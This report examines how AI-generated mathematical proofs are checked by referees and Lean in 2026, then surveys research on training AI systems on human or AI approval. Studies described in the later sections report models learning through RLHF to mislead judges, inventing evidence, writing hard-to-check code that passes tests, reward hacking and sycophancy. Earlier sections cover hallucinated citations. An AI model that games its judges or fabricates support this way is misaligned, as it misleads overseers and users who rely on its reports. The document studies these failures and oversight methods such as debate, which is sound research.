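*AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that ChatGPT got four or five problems right and ProofCouncil six or seven, with the ranges reflecting a few borderline answers. On a problem about matroids, which are abstract models of independence, ProofCouncil relied on a fact that it wrongly attributed to published papers. Referees debated whether to ask for major revisions or reject the answer. They thought the fact was probably true and, unlike Heegner's readers, tried at once to fill the gap. They spent a long time looking for ways to prove the fact, but the editors rejected the answer.

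*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) gives a rough measure of how often referees agreed about AI proofs. To build a set of reliably graded proofs, the paper excluded the weakest system and kept only proofs on which the referees agreed. That left 16 of about 29 proofs, 13 flawed and 3 correct. Not all the disagreements were about correctness. For example, one referee called ProofCouncil's answer to the first problem essentially flawless, while another accepted its mathematics but wanted clearer wording.

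The faulty answers were often hard to spot because they explained the routine steps in great detail and hurried over the difficult one. One ChatGPT answer relied on a theorem it credited to an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem. The paper contained no such theorem, and the invented one was essentially the result ChatGPT had to prove. A referee wrote that the answer "trivially deduces the desired theorem from the one it hallucinated". Another ChatGPT answer cited a real result as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, meaning that any exceptions are negligible in size. Abouzaid and colleagues thought a non-expert would struggle to find that error, as Kempe's readers had struggled to find his.

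The referees were willing to accept unfamiliar arguments. ProofCouncil's answer to a problem about a randomly disturbed heat equation took a different route from the human solution and proved a stronger intermediate result, and all three referees rated it essentially flawless. But they already knew from the human solution that the conclusion was right, so they had less reason to be suspicious than a journal referee would.

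Some correct proofs would have failed under a journal's usual rules. The referees agreed that one UCLA answer was correct but too badly written to publish. ProofCouncil's answer to a problem about Möbius bands followed a recent paper by Richard Schwartz almost line by line in places without citing it, and a journal would probably have rejected it immediately. The organisers' rule about bad writing and citations prevented these false rejections, and no later report seems to have overturned any of the 17 passes.

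Referees' time is scarce compared with AI output. ChatGPT's ten answers cost $117, while grading all 39 answers took 30 specialists two days. In the third round, whose results came out on 14 October, the organisers penalised wrong proofs by having referees score each answer from −1 to 1, with 0.5 needed to pass. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), ProofCouncil gave passing answers to nine problems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to seven, Siege to three, and two other systems to four and none. Siege declined to answer five problems and scored zero on each. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling these figures with June's, because the problems and the scoring both changed.

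### What a Lean check settles

No panel could referee a million-line proof this way. For such proofs, mathematicians use Lean, a programming language in which an author writes every definition, statement and step in a form a computer can check. Turning ordinary mathematics into such code is called formalisation. A small program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the axioms of mathematics or from results it has already checked. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had bugs, like any software, but that people have written kernels in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

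If Lean accepts a proof that uses no extra axioms or unfinished steps, the exact statement in the code is almost certainly a theorem. People still have to decide whether that statement is the problem they meant to solve. For example, someone could formalise the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, but restrict it to a region where the function never equals zero. The resulting statement would be true and easy to prove, but proving it would make no progress on the real problem.

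People also have to decide whether the written argument is sound, because the code may prove the same theorem in a different way. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show this with a school-level example. They asked GPT-6 Astra to turn a faulty proof into Lean. The theorem is that $p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. The faulty proof factorises it as

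$$p(x) = (x-1)(x+1)^2$$

and claims that both factors are non-negative. At $x = 0$ this product is −1, but $p(0) = 1$. Astra quietly used the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true and the code proves it, but the original argument is still wrong.

Made-up numbers show why the formal statement matters most when a claim is surprising. Suppose experts give a claim a 5% chance of being true, and that every true claim arrives with a sound proof. A referee who passes 90% of sound proofs and 10% of faulty ones raises the probability to

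$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 32\%$$

If Lean accepts every sound proof and lets through only one false claim in 10,000, the probability that an accepted claim is true rises to 99.8%. But if there is a one in 100 chance that the code for a false claim states an easier theorem, the probability is only 84%. Because the kernel is so reliable, nearly all the remaining doubt is then about whether the code states the intended theorem, which people must check by reading the statement themselves.

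### Navier–Stokes, 8 September

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth, or its speed can become infinite in a finite time (a blowup). In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a US foundation, made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

On 8 September OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents running an unreleased model had proved that a blowup can happen. Mint reported that the agents took about 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to formalise and verify it. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest and an outside force pushes it, which Clay's official statement of the problem allows. The proof therefore left open whether a fluid can blow up without such a force. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize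 Problems* (2026) attributes mathematicians' confidence in the result to the Lean check. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on his and Levent Alpöge's unpublished work on related equations, which OpenAI denied.

Bastounis and colleagues found that OpenAI's paper differs from its Lean code. One mismatch concerns a bound on the solution $\varphi$ of a simpler equation, $N\varphi = F$. The paper claims that controlling $m+4$ derivatives of $F$ is enough to control $m$ derivatives of $\varphi$, but the Lean code proves this only with $m+5$ derivatives of $F$.

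The paper's version still looks sound. A function that repeats in two directions, like $F$, is a sum of waves, each labelled by a pair of whole numbers $k$. Controlling $m+4$ derivatives of $F$ makes the size of wave $k$ at most a constant times $(1+|k|)^{-(m+4)}$. Solving the equation can enlarge each wave by a factor of about $1+|k|$, and taking $m$ derivatives multiplies it by up to about $(1+|k|)^m$. The result is

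$$(1+|k|)^{-(m+4)} \times (1+|k|) \times (1+|k|)^m = (1+|k|)^{-3}$$

The number of pairs $k$ at a distance of about $r$ from zero grows in proportion to $r$, so the waves at that distance add up to roughly $r \times r^{-3} = r^{-2}$. The total over all distances is therefore finite. The argument holds if the enlargement factor is right. It is ordinary mathematics that a reader must check, because the Lean code doesn't contain it.

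The other main mismatch, a larger one, is in a bound on how pressure moves through the fluid. The bound has a different form in the code, and neither version clearly implies the other. The code also proves its version by a different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's paper needs the same peer review as any other proof, but they do not claim it is wrong. They also show that translating mathematical writing faithfully into code is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. No program can therefore be right about every text, but people can still compare a particular paper with a particular piece of code, as Bastounis and colleagues did. They also asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies in the paper's bound on derivatives, and it found the missing derivative in under four minutes.

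Anders Hansen, one of the three, said in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* that he thought the Lean code solved the problem. OpenAI said its models might have found two distinct proofs. Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its own review would be "deliberately unhurried".

### The 722 manuscripts, 6 October

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 mathematical problems, and within a day it withdrew three. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on a construction affected by the error. Mint reported that OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations.

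Those 17 manuscripts are about 2.4% of the total, which is a minimum error rate because few people can have read many of the manuscripts so soon. The withdrawals also show how an error can spread when one system writes many connected papers at once. Human authors also build on each other's mistakes, but usually over years, so someone may notice the error before it spreads far.

OpenAI said it had formalised 300 of the main results by publication. A reader of those can concentrate on whether the code states the right theorem, but someone must read the argument to check any of the others.

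### A manuscript that a referee would reject

*OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (24tv.ua, 2026) summarises in Russian an article for *The Conversation* in which the mathematician Melissa Lee described two reactions to the manuscripts. A senior colleague of hers tried to read one on a problem that had long interested him, but found it so hard to follow that he said he would reject it at once if a journal sent it to him. Lee asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the most striking results, and its response described the result as a serious hallucination that nobody should cite, submit or circulate as a proof without a full expert audit.

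Either reaction could be a false rejection, but the summary does not name the manuscripts, so readers cannot tell from it whether the results have held up. The colleague objected to the writing. A journal may reasonably reject a paper that its readers could not use, but that would not show that the theorem was false. The chatbot judged the claim itself, perhaps mainly by how improbable it sounded, but its advice to wait for an audit was sensible.

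Lee did not object to AI results in general. In an earlier Monash Lens article, *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever*, she described how a colleague used an OpenAI model and a supercomputing cluster to find a mathematical object that she and her collaborators had sought for more than two years.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis, 26 October

On 26 October OpenAI announced solutions to three more long-standing problems. One proved the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a thin needle needs to turn around in, in every dimension. Mathematicians had already proved it in up to three dimensions. Another disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists had long assumed to be true.

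The hypothesis concerns logic puzzles with $n$ yes-or-no unknowns, where each condition involves at most three of them. Trying every combination takes about $2^n$ steps. Better algorithms reduce the exponent to a fraction of $n$, and the hypothesis is that this fraction cannot get arbitrarily close to zero. A disproof must show that for every positive fraction, however small, some algorithm achieves it. With 1,000 unknowns and a fraction of 0.01, the number of steps would be about $2^{10}$, or roughly 1,000, instead of $2^{1000}$. Such an algorithm might need so many additional steps that it would be useful only on puzzles too big for anyone to attempt. OpenAI said the disproof "re-opens questions" about how quickly computers can perform many tasks.

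Researchers have proved many results on the assumption that the hypothesis is true, so this disproof conflicts with accepted belief more than the other claims announced in 2026, and specialists have good reason to suspect an error. The danger is that they will dismiss the argument without finding the mistake they expect, whereas Kempe's readers wanted to believe his conclusion and didn't check his argument carefully enough. OpenAI released the model's full output for this result and the Kakeya conjecture. No independent verdict on the disproof seems to have appeared by late November, so it should not yet count as either a discovery or a mistake.

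### Yang–Mills, 26 October to 10 November

OpenAI's other announcement that day concerned Yang–Mills theory, the equations that physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. Solving the Millennium problem requires showing that the theory exists, meaning that it makes sense without simplifying approximations, and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed only the existence part.

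The company published no proof at first. A committee of five outside physicists examined the work and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. Mint reported that they had checked whether the Lean formalisation, about a million lines long, matched the real problem. They published the code, but the model's 1,147-page written proof remained secret, and the physicists said of it, "we do not claim to fully understand".

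The committee's approval therefore covers only the formal statement, since the physicists relied on Lean to check the logic. That is a reasonable division of labour, but existence is harder to state formally than many problems, because someone must first define what counts as a quantum theory. If the definition required too little, proving the theorem would be easier than solving the problem. OpenAI also chose the committee. Other specialists can now read the code and check the physicists' judgement.

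Experts had reason to expect the conclusion. Physicists trust the theory because its predictions match experiments very closely, and the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, called the result a "very important milestone" and thought ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. He guessed that a proof of the mass gap was still far off.

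### The Riemann hypothesis, 20 November

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, $\zeta(s)$, which takes in a complex number and returns another. Complex numbers have two parts, the first of which is called the real part. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. Riemann proposed in 1859 that all those other points have a real part of exactly one half:

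$$\zeta(s) = 0 \ \text{ and } \ s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \ldots\} \quad \Rightarrow \quad \mathrm{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the number of primes differs as little as possible from the formula that estimates it. Computers had confirmed the hypothesis for trillions of zeros of the zeta function, but they cannot check all of the zeros because there are infinitely many.

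Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of the company's AI model, Claude. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files, but did not release the more than 250,000 pages of work behind the proof. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he wrote that Claude had "far outpaced" him near the end and that he was presenting the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it.

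Reports conflict about who has checked the proof, mostly because they describe the situation on different days. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reported on 20 November that nobody had independently verified it, which was true then. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain Lean and its shared library of mathematics, certified in a joint statement that "both the statement and the proof" were correct. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed it. Mint's headline calls these two groups "separate", but they made one joint assessment, and both work on Lean.

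University mathematicians checked the proof separately. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled every file without error and confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, so it did not assume the hypothesis as an extra axiom. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that he also ran several independent checkers, including nanoda, which accepted the proof in about 28 minutes, and con-leche, which took about three. The designers of con-leche have formally proved that it cannot accept an incorrect proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

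The formal statement is unusually trustworthy because people had written it before the proof existed. Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* reported a formal version of the Riemann hypothesis for the Mathlib library in July 2025. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the checkers confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly the statement in the library, and used two comparison tools to check that it had not been replaced by an easier one. Sutherland also used the proof to derive a statement that mathematicians already knew to be equivalent to the hypothesis. That step would probably have failed if the formal version had been subtly wrong.

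The code also proves a generalised version for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, but not the broadest generalisation. Alpöge has not published a written argument for others to check. Rubinstein has posted a draft explanation of the methods to help other mathematicians follow them.

### The second Navier–Stokes paper, 20 November

On the same day, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming a blowup with no outside force, the case that OpenAI's September proof had left open. The paper is short enough for a person to read, but its result was much less certain than the Riemann proof. A key step relies on a file of numerical data, and Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that the team had not released the file with the paper. Nobody outside the team could finish checking the proof without it. The team said it would release the file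 later.

The table gives the position of each claim as December 2026 began, from reports up to late November.

| Claim | Lean check | Who has checked the formal statement | Written argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | Accepted | Hansen thinks it is right; Clay's review continues | Public, but differs from the code |
| 722 manuscripts | About 300 main results formalised | No overall check reported | Public; 3 withdrawn and 14 revised |
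| Disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | None reported | None reported | Public; no independent verdict reported |
| Yang–Mills existence | Accepted | Five physicists | Not released |
| Riemann hypothesis | Accepted by several checkers | Lean and Mathlib communities, Sutherland, Rubinstein | Not released |
| Navier–Stokes with no outside force | None reported | None reported | Public, but a data file is missing |

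On 22 November the Clay institute's website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved, which reflects its rules and implies no doubt about the proof. Clay will consider a prize only after a solution has appeared in a qualifying publication, at least two years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it. Mathematicians disagree about the value of a proof that a computer has checked but nobody has read in full. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, who leads a project to formalise a proof of the prime number theorem, said that the computer was "way pickier than I am". Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading user of Lean, told a Royal Society meeting in October that the AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

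## Whether experts would misjudge AI work beyond their understanding

Lean can check a proof that no mathematician has read, but no program can check a theory of disease or an interpretation of history in the same way. For that kind of work, AI developers often use judges' opinions both to evaluate a model's outputs and to train the model towards the outputs rated highly. Geologists' rejection of continental drift did not change Wegener's mind, but training on approval moves a model towards what its judges believe.

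The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or score a model's answers, and developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict those judgments. They then train the first model to earn high scores from the reward model. In a newer version, another AI model judges the answers.

### How judges' errors become a model's habits

Judges cannot observe correctness directly, so they reward answers that look correct to them. Some correct answers look wrong because they are surprising, and some wrong ones look right because they are familiar, well written or backed by invented evidence. Training on the judges' scores therefore makes correct but surprising answers rarer and wrong but convincing ones more common. A developer who measures progress by the judges' approval will not notice this, because approval will still rise.

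*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses an AI judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Noise tends to cancel out over many answers, but a bias, such as a preference for long answers, shifts the score in the same direction every time. Reward hacking, which means earning a higher score without doing the task better, happens when training increases the bias term.

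Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard idealised formula for how training changes a model's answers. If $r$ is the score of an answer and $\beta$ is how hard training pushes towards high scores, then

$$\text{new share} = \frac{\text{old share} \times e^{\beta r}}{\text{total of (old share} \times e^{\beta r}) \text{ over all answers}}$$

The table applies this to invented figures, with $\beta = 5$ and the score equal to the proportion of judges who approve.

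| Kind of answer | Judges who approve | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and expected | 90% | 30% | 77% |
| Correct but surprising | 40% | 10% | 2% |
| Wrong but convincing | 70% | 20% | 19% |
| Obviously wrong | 10% | 40% | 2% |

Training raised the share of correct answers from 40% to 79%, but it removed most of the surprising correct answers along with the obvious mistakes. Convincing mistakes grew from a third of all errors to about nine-tenths, so most of the remaining errors were the kind that judges are worst at catching.

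The outcome is much worse on a question where the accepted answer is wrong, as it was for ulcers in 1983. Suppose the model gives the accepted answer 60% of the time, the correct one 10% and obvious nonsense 30%, with approval rates of 90%, 40% and 10% respectively. After the same training, it gives the accepted answer 98% of the time and the correct one about 1%.

Shapira and colleagues proved that light training increases sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief, whenever the reward model scores agreement above correction on average. Such reward gaps were common in their experiments, and behaviour drifted in every configuration they tried. The drift is small if the model already gives the same answer nearly every time. Other things being equal, a model that agrees half the time shifts about 25 times as much as one that agrees 1% of the time.

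They also worked out the smallest penalty on agreement that stops sycophancy from increasing. To use such a penalty, developers must know which bias to correct. They can recognise agreement with a user's false claim when the right answer is known, but nobody knows in advance which of a field's accepted beliefs are wrong.

### The 1,000 claims again

The example at the start of this report assumed that 2% of unprecedented claims were correct. A strong AI system might do much better, so suppose that half of its 1,000 claims are correct. The same reviewers, using their looser standard, accept 60% of the correct claims (300) and 5% of the wrong ones (25). They reject the other 200 correct claims.

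Now suppose that training on approval makes wrong claims more convincing, so that reviewers accept 40% of them. In the last column, the model also replaces the 200 correct claims that reviewers reject with convincing wrong ones. All the figures are illustrative.

| | Before training | Wrong claims more convincing | Surprising claims dropped too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct claims made | 500 | 500 | 300 |
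| Wrong claims made | 500 | 500 | 700 |
| Correct claims accepted | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Wrong claims accepted | 25 | 200 | 280 |
| Correct claims lost to rejection | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Share of all claims accepted | 33% | 50% | 58% |
| Share of accepted claims that are correct | 92% | 60% | 52% |

Approval rises at each step while the accepted claims become less reliable. The reviewers make no false rejections in the last column only because the model no longer produces correct claims that they would reject. Anyone who followed up the rejected claims, as researchers did with journal manuscripts, would find no correct ones.

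### Experiments on approval and correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training on human approval makes a model more convincing without making it more correct. In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run.

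The researchers trained the reading model with either a reward model built for the task or one built from the public's general preferences between chatbot answers. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because students in a pilot study had checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

| Task | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
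|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training the models to win approval barely improved their correctness. The trained reading model invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the students' tests. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of approval, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

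Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to build on this experiment and found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The code never gave the reward model the passage, so the model could not determine which answer was right. It gave the reading model only a short piece of the passage, which in about 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. In one rerun, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

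A repeat of one of the two reading experiments used full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and reward hacking disappeared. It did not return when the passages were cut again and the newer model was kept, so the original result depended on more than the missing text. There was too little computing power to examine the other settings properly, and the study was not repeated with human judges.

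In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original team said that cutting long inputs is common, and that a reward model without the passage imitates a person who has no time to read it. The first defence does not support the claim that standard training misleads people, because a developer who wants correct answers would try not to hide the evidence from the model. The second has some merit here, because an expert who cannot follow an AI's reasoning is much like a judge who has not read the passage. But a more capable AI would know the answer, whereas the model in the reading task usually could not.

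The programming result has held up better. The critics found that the set-up cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. They still wrote that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults explained most of the effect. They also agreed that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and noted that this had happened in products trained on users' feedback.

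Other experiments have found approval and accuracy diverging. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. In a marketplace test, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements).

### People judging answers they cannot work out

In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), students judged chatbots' answers to problems about digital circuits. On seven questions where no chatbot matched the official solution, students judged the wrong answers correct 68% of the time. The researchers attributed this to the chatbots' plausible explanations. Kempe's readers made the same mistake, although they were professional mathematicians.

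*On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), a survey of about 22 people, found that participants believed an AI's answers more often than they said they could verify them. On one problem, 94% believed the answer and 80% said they could prove it. Participants rated their own abilities, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

People also reject AI judgements that are right. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports a study in which about 370 people saw an AI's estimates of whether someone was lying. Participants who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies departed further from its estimates (a moderate correlation of 0.34). This fits Bao and colleagues' finding that highly cited scientists were less willing to adopt AI ideas.

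These studies show that people who cannot solve a problem often misjudge a fluent answer to it, accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones. The participants were students, hired readers and members of the public, mostly with little time, so the studies do not show how specialists would treat a correct AI claim that contradicts their field if they had weeks to review it. The referees in the June First Proof test were specialists, but they already had a correct solution for comparison.

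### Comparing AI with human discoverers

AI systems can make far more claims than people can. Warren and Marshall had one surprising claim to defend, whereas OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in a day. A reviewer with 40 hours can spend four hours on each of ten papers, but less than two and a half minutes on each of a thousand. That is less time than Wen and colleagues gave their readers, so reviewers would have to rely more on first impressions, and training AI systems on human approval improves the first impressions their work makes.

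A trained model may also argue better than the discoverers in these cases did. Semmelweis lost support by writing a long, repetitive book and insulting his colleagues, and Heegner lost support because his paper was hard to follow. If AI systems explain their correct claims more clearly, experts may reject fewer of them. But the same skill makes their wrong claims harder to catch, and experts can no longer treat a clear, confident explanation as a sign that its author understands the subject.

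Human scientists can mislead too, as Schön did by drawing curves that matched the theory. The risk to their careers deters most of them, but an AI system has no career to lose, so this protection against false claims is missing. Career concerns also cause discoveries to be lost. Polanyi believed he had needed more acceptable work to survive professionally, and a student hid a quasicrystal slide to avoid two more years of study. A model has no such concerns, but training on approval can have the same effect by lowering the score of every unpopular claim.

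Experts can test an AI system in ways they could not test Wegener. They can ask it the same question a hundred times, give it problems whose answers they have withheld, and measure how often its confident claims are right. Chess grandmasters trusted AlphaZero's strange moves because of such a record. But a record in chess or mathematics is weaker evidence for a system's claims in medicine, and a record based on people's approval may only show how convincing the system is.

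Some discoverers acted before experts agreed with them. Semmelweis made his students wash their hands before he had persuaded anyone abroad, and Lykoudis claimed to have treated 30,000 patients with an unapproved drug. An AI system that runs a laboratory or writes software, or a company that trusts it, could act on the system's conclusions sooner and on a larger scale. Experts who doubted those conclusions could then slow the work only if they had been given the power to stop it. Without that power, they would do less harm by rejecting a correct claim, but they would also be less able to prevent harm from a false one.

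### Whether checking is easier than producing

Whether experts would misjudge AI work beyond their understanding depends largely on whether they can check work they could not have produced. Sometimes people clearly can. For example, finding two primes whose product is 8,633 might require trying all 24 primes up to 89, but checking the answer, 89 × 97, takes one multiplication.

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in 2022 that evaluating work is easier than producing it for most tasks people care about. He included academic research, where reviewing is unreliable but takes much less effort than doing the work. If he is right, people can supervise AI systems somewhat more capable than themselves, and can use AI assistants to supervise even more capable ones. Methods meant to achieve this are called scalable oversight.

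Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed one such method, debate, in 2018. Two AI systems argue before a judge, and each is rewarded for winning. Irving hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so the judge would need to check only the disputed point. For example, readers of Kempe's proof missed its flaw for eleven years, but a critic could have convinced them in a few minutes by showing them the nine-country map and pointing to the two neighbouring countries that both turn blue.

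John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied in 2022 that checking work is not generally easier than producing it. For example, anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but no method can decide for every program whether it stops. Checking can be harder because the checker must handle whatever is submitted, while the producer can choose work whose properties are already known. Wentworth has also stressed that a judge cannot check for a problem without knowing that it might exist. Crystallographers could check every step of the proof against fivefold symmetry and still miss that it did not cover all ordered solids.

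Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, made a stronger objection the same year. He argued that human raters make systematic errors, and that a system trained on their ratings learns those errors too. He also argued that people could not check the plans of a system that understood a subject much better than they did, because they could not foresee all the consequences. His conclusion is hard to test on present systems. It also does not imply that checking fails as soon as an AI knows more than its judge, because a judge who cannot foresee every consequence may still be able to test the important ones.

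The historical cases support both answers, because some claims were harder to check than others. Vine, Matthews and Morley needed only a few pages to explain the magnetic stripes, and researchers tested the idea with ship surveys within three years. Testing whether clearing an infection prevented ulcers took most of a decade. Schön could invent data with less work than other laboratories needed to try to build his devices. Claims were easiest to check when they came with a specific prediction that others could measure.

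Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate in training. They used mathematics problems with known answers to measure how often the judge was wrong, but did not use those answers in training. The judge was a smaller Google model that could solve about two-thirds of the problems. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

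With a single model and no critic, the judge's scores kept rising while the solutions became less accurate and the judge became worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, whose reward rose as the solver's fell. If six of the judge's eight votes favoured the solution, the solver scored 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

| Training method | Best accuracy on new problems |
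|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers supplied as the reward | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using a weak judge. It also kept accuracy near its best level as training continued, whereas accuracy fell without it. This stability matters more than the two-point gain in accuracy because a developer without an answer key could not tell when to stop training. Making the judge weaker sped up the reward hacking, but adding a round in which the solver answered the critic compensated for this.

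Debate could also teach a model to cause false rejections. In early trials without a word limit, the critic's objections grew much longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Many of the solutions it defeated must have been correct, since the solver was right more often than not. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also stopped the critic from explaining some points properly. They think debate training will probably teach the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

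The experiment supports Leike and Irving's view for mathematics problems whose answers a judge can often work out. The judge was only somewhat weaker than the solver, so the experiment provides little evidence about Yudkowsky's case, in which the judge understands almost none of the work.

### AI systems as reviewers

If people cannot read everything that AI systems produce, developers may ask other AI systems to judge it. These reviewers have no rival theory to protect and can read a thousand papers. They could still reject correct work if they have learned the field's accepted beliefs or are too suspicious of data.

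Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *DISCERN*, gave eight AI models real life-science data, planting a fault in some tasks and leaving the data sound in others. The instructions were the same in both cases, so they did not reveal whether the data was faulty. The models correctly accepted sound data in only 19 of 64 evaluations. Claude Opus 5 accepted five of its eight sound datasets, while GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest overall score, accepted one. With so few datasets per model, the ranking is uncertain, but the general tendency to reject sound data is clear.

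Huang and colleagues then asked each model what it expected to find and showed it evidence that conflicted with its answer. Astra declined to propose a hypothesis in every such case. Kimi K3, an openly released model, proposed one in 92.3% of its cases. Neither result proves good judgement, because a model that responds the same way in nearly every case may be ignoring the strength of the evidence.

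Some of Astra's caution was probably right. In some cases the researchers had altered a well-established result to create the conflict, so a real scientist would have had good reason to suspect an error. In 14 of the 19 tasks where it declined, Astra gave an explicit reason based on the evidence, and it followed conflicting evidence in a separate test on nuclear decay. But a reviewer that always declined would have rejected the findings of Avery, Marshall and Shechtman, whose evidence also conflicted with what people expected.

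AI systems that do research often automatically check whether an idea is new, and they may discard ideas that fail before any person sees them. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such checks on two sets of proposals. The first set, which a check should reject, contained 380 disguised copies, made by rewording each of 95 published papers in four ways. The second, which a check should pass, contained 400 ideas that were absent from earlier papers but that researchers later carried out at least partly.

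| Novelty check | Disguised copies rejected | Later-realised ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ResearchAgent | 89% | 98.5% |
| Retrieval filter | 100% | 96% |
| AI Scientist v1 | 100% | 52% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 95% | 39% |
| CoI-Agent | 97% | 3.8% |
| ClaimNov (Liu and colleagues' own) | 97% | 1.5% |
| ScholarEval | 0% | 0% |

The retrieval filter rejected nearly everything. It caught every copy, but it also rejected 94% of the same proposals when it no longer had the original paper to match them against. ScholarEval made the opposite error and passed everything. The last of the seven checks, which compared only wording, caught 22% of the copies and rejected none of the ideas that were later realised.

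CoI-Agent and ClaimNov did well on both sets, which they could not have done just by applying a stricter or looser standard. ClaimNov splits a proposal into separate claims and looks for earlier work on each, so it doesn't reject a whole proposal because one claim is familiar. Without that breakdown, the same judging model rejected 11.8% of the later-realised ideas instead of 1.5%. Using the evidence better reduced these wrongful rejections without much increasing the opposite error.

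These checks tested only whether an idea was new, and later publication does not prove an idea correct. AI models also generated the later-realised ideas and judged which ones researchers had carried out. The results therefore show that automatic checks can discard work that a field later pursues, but not how many true discoveries they would lose.

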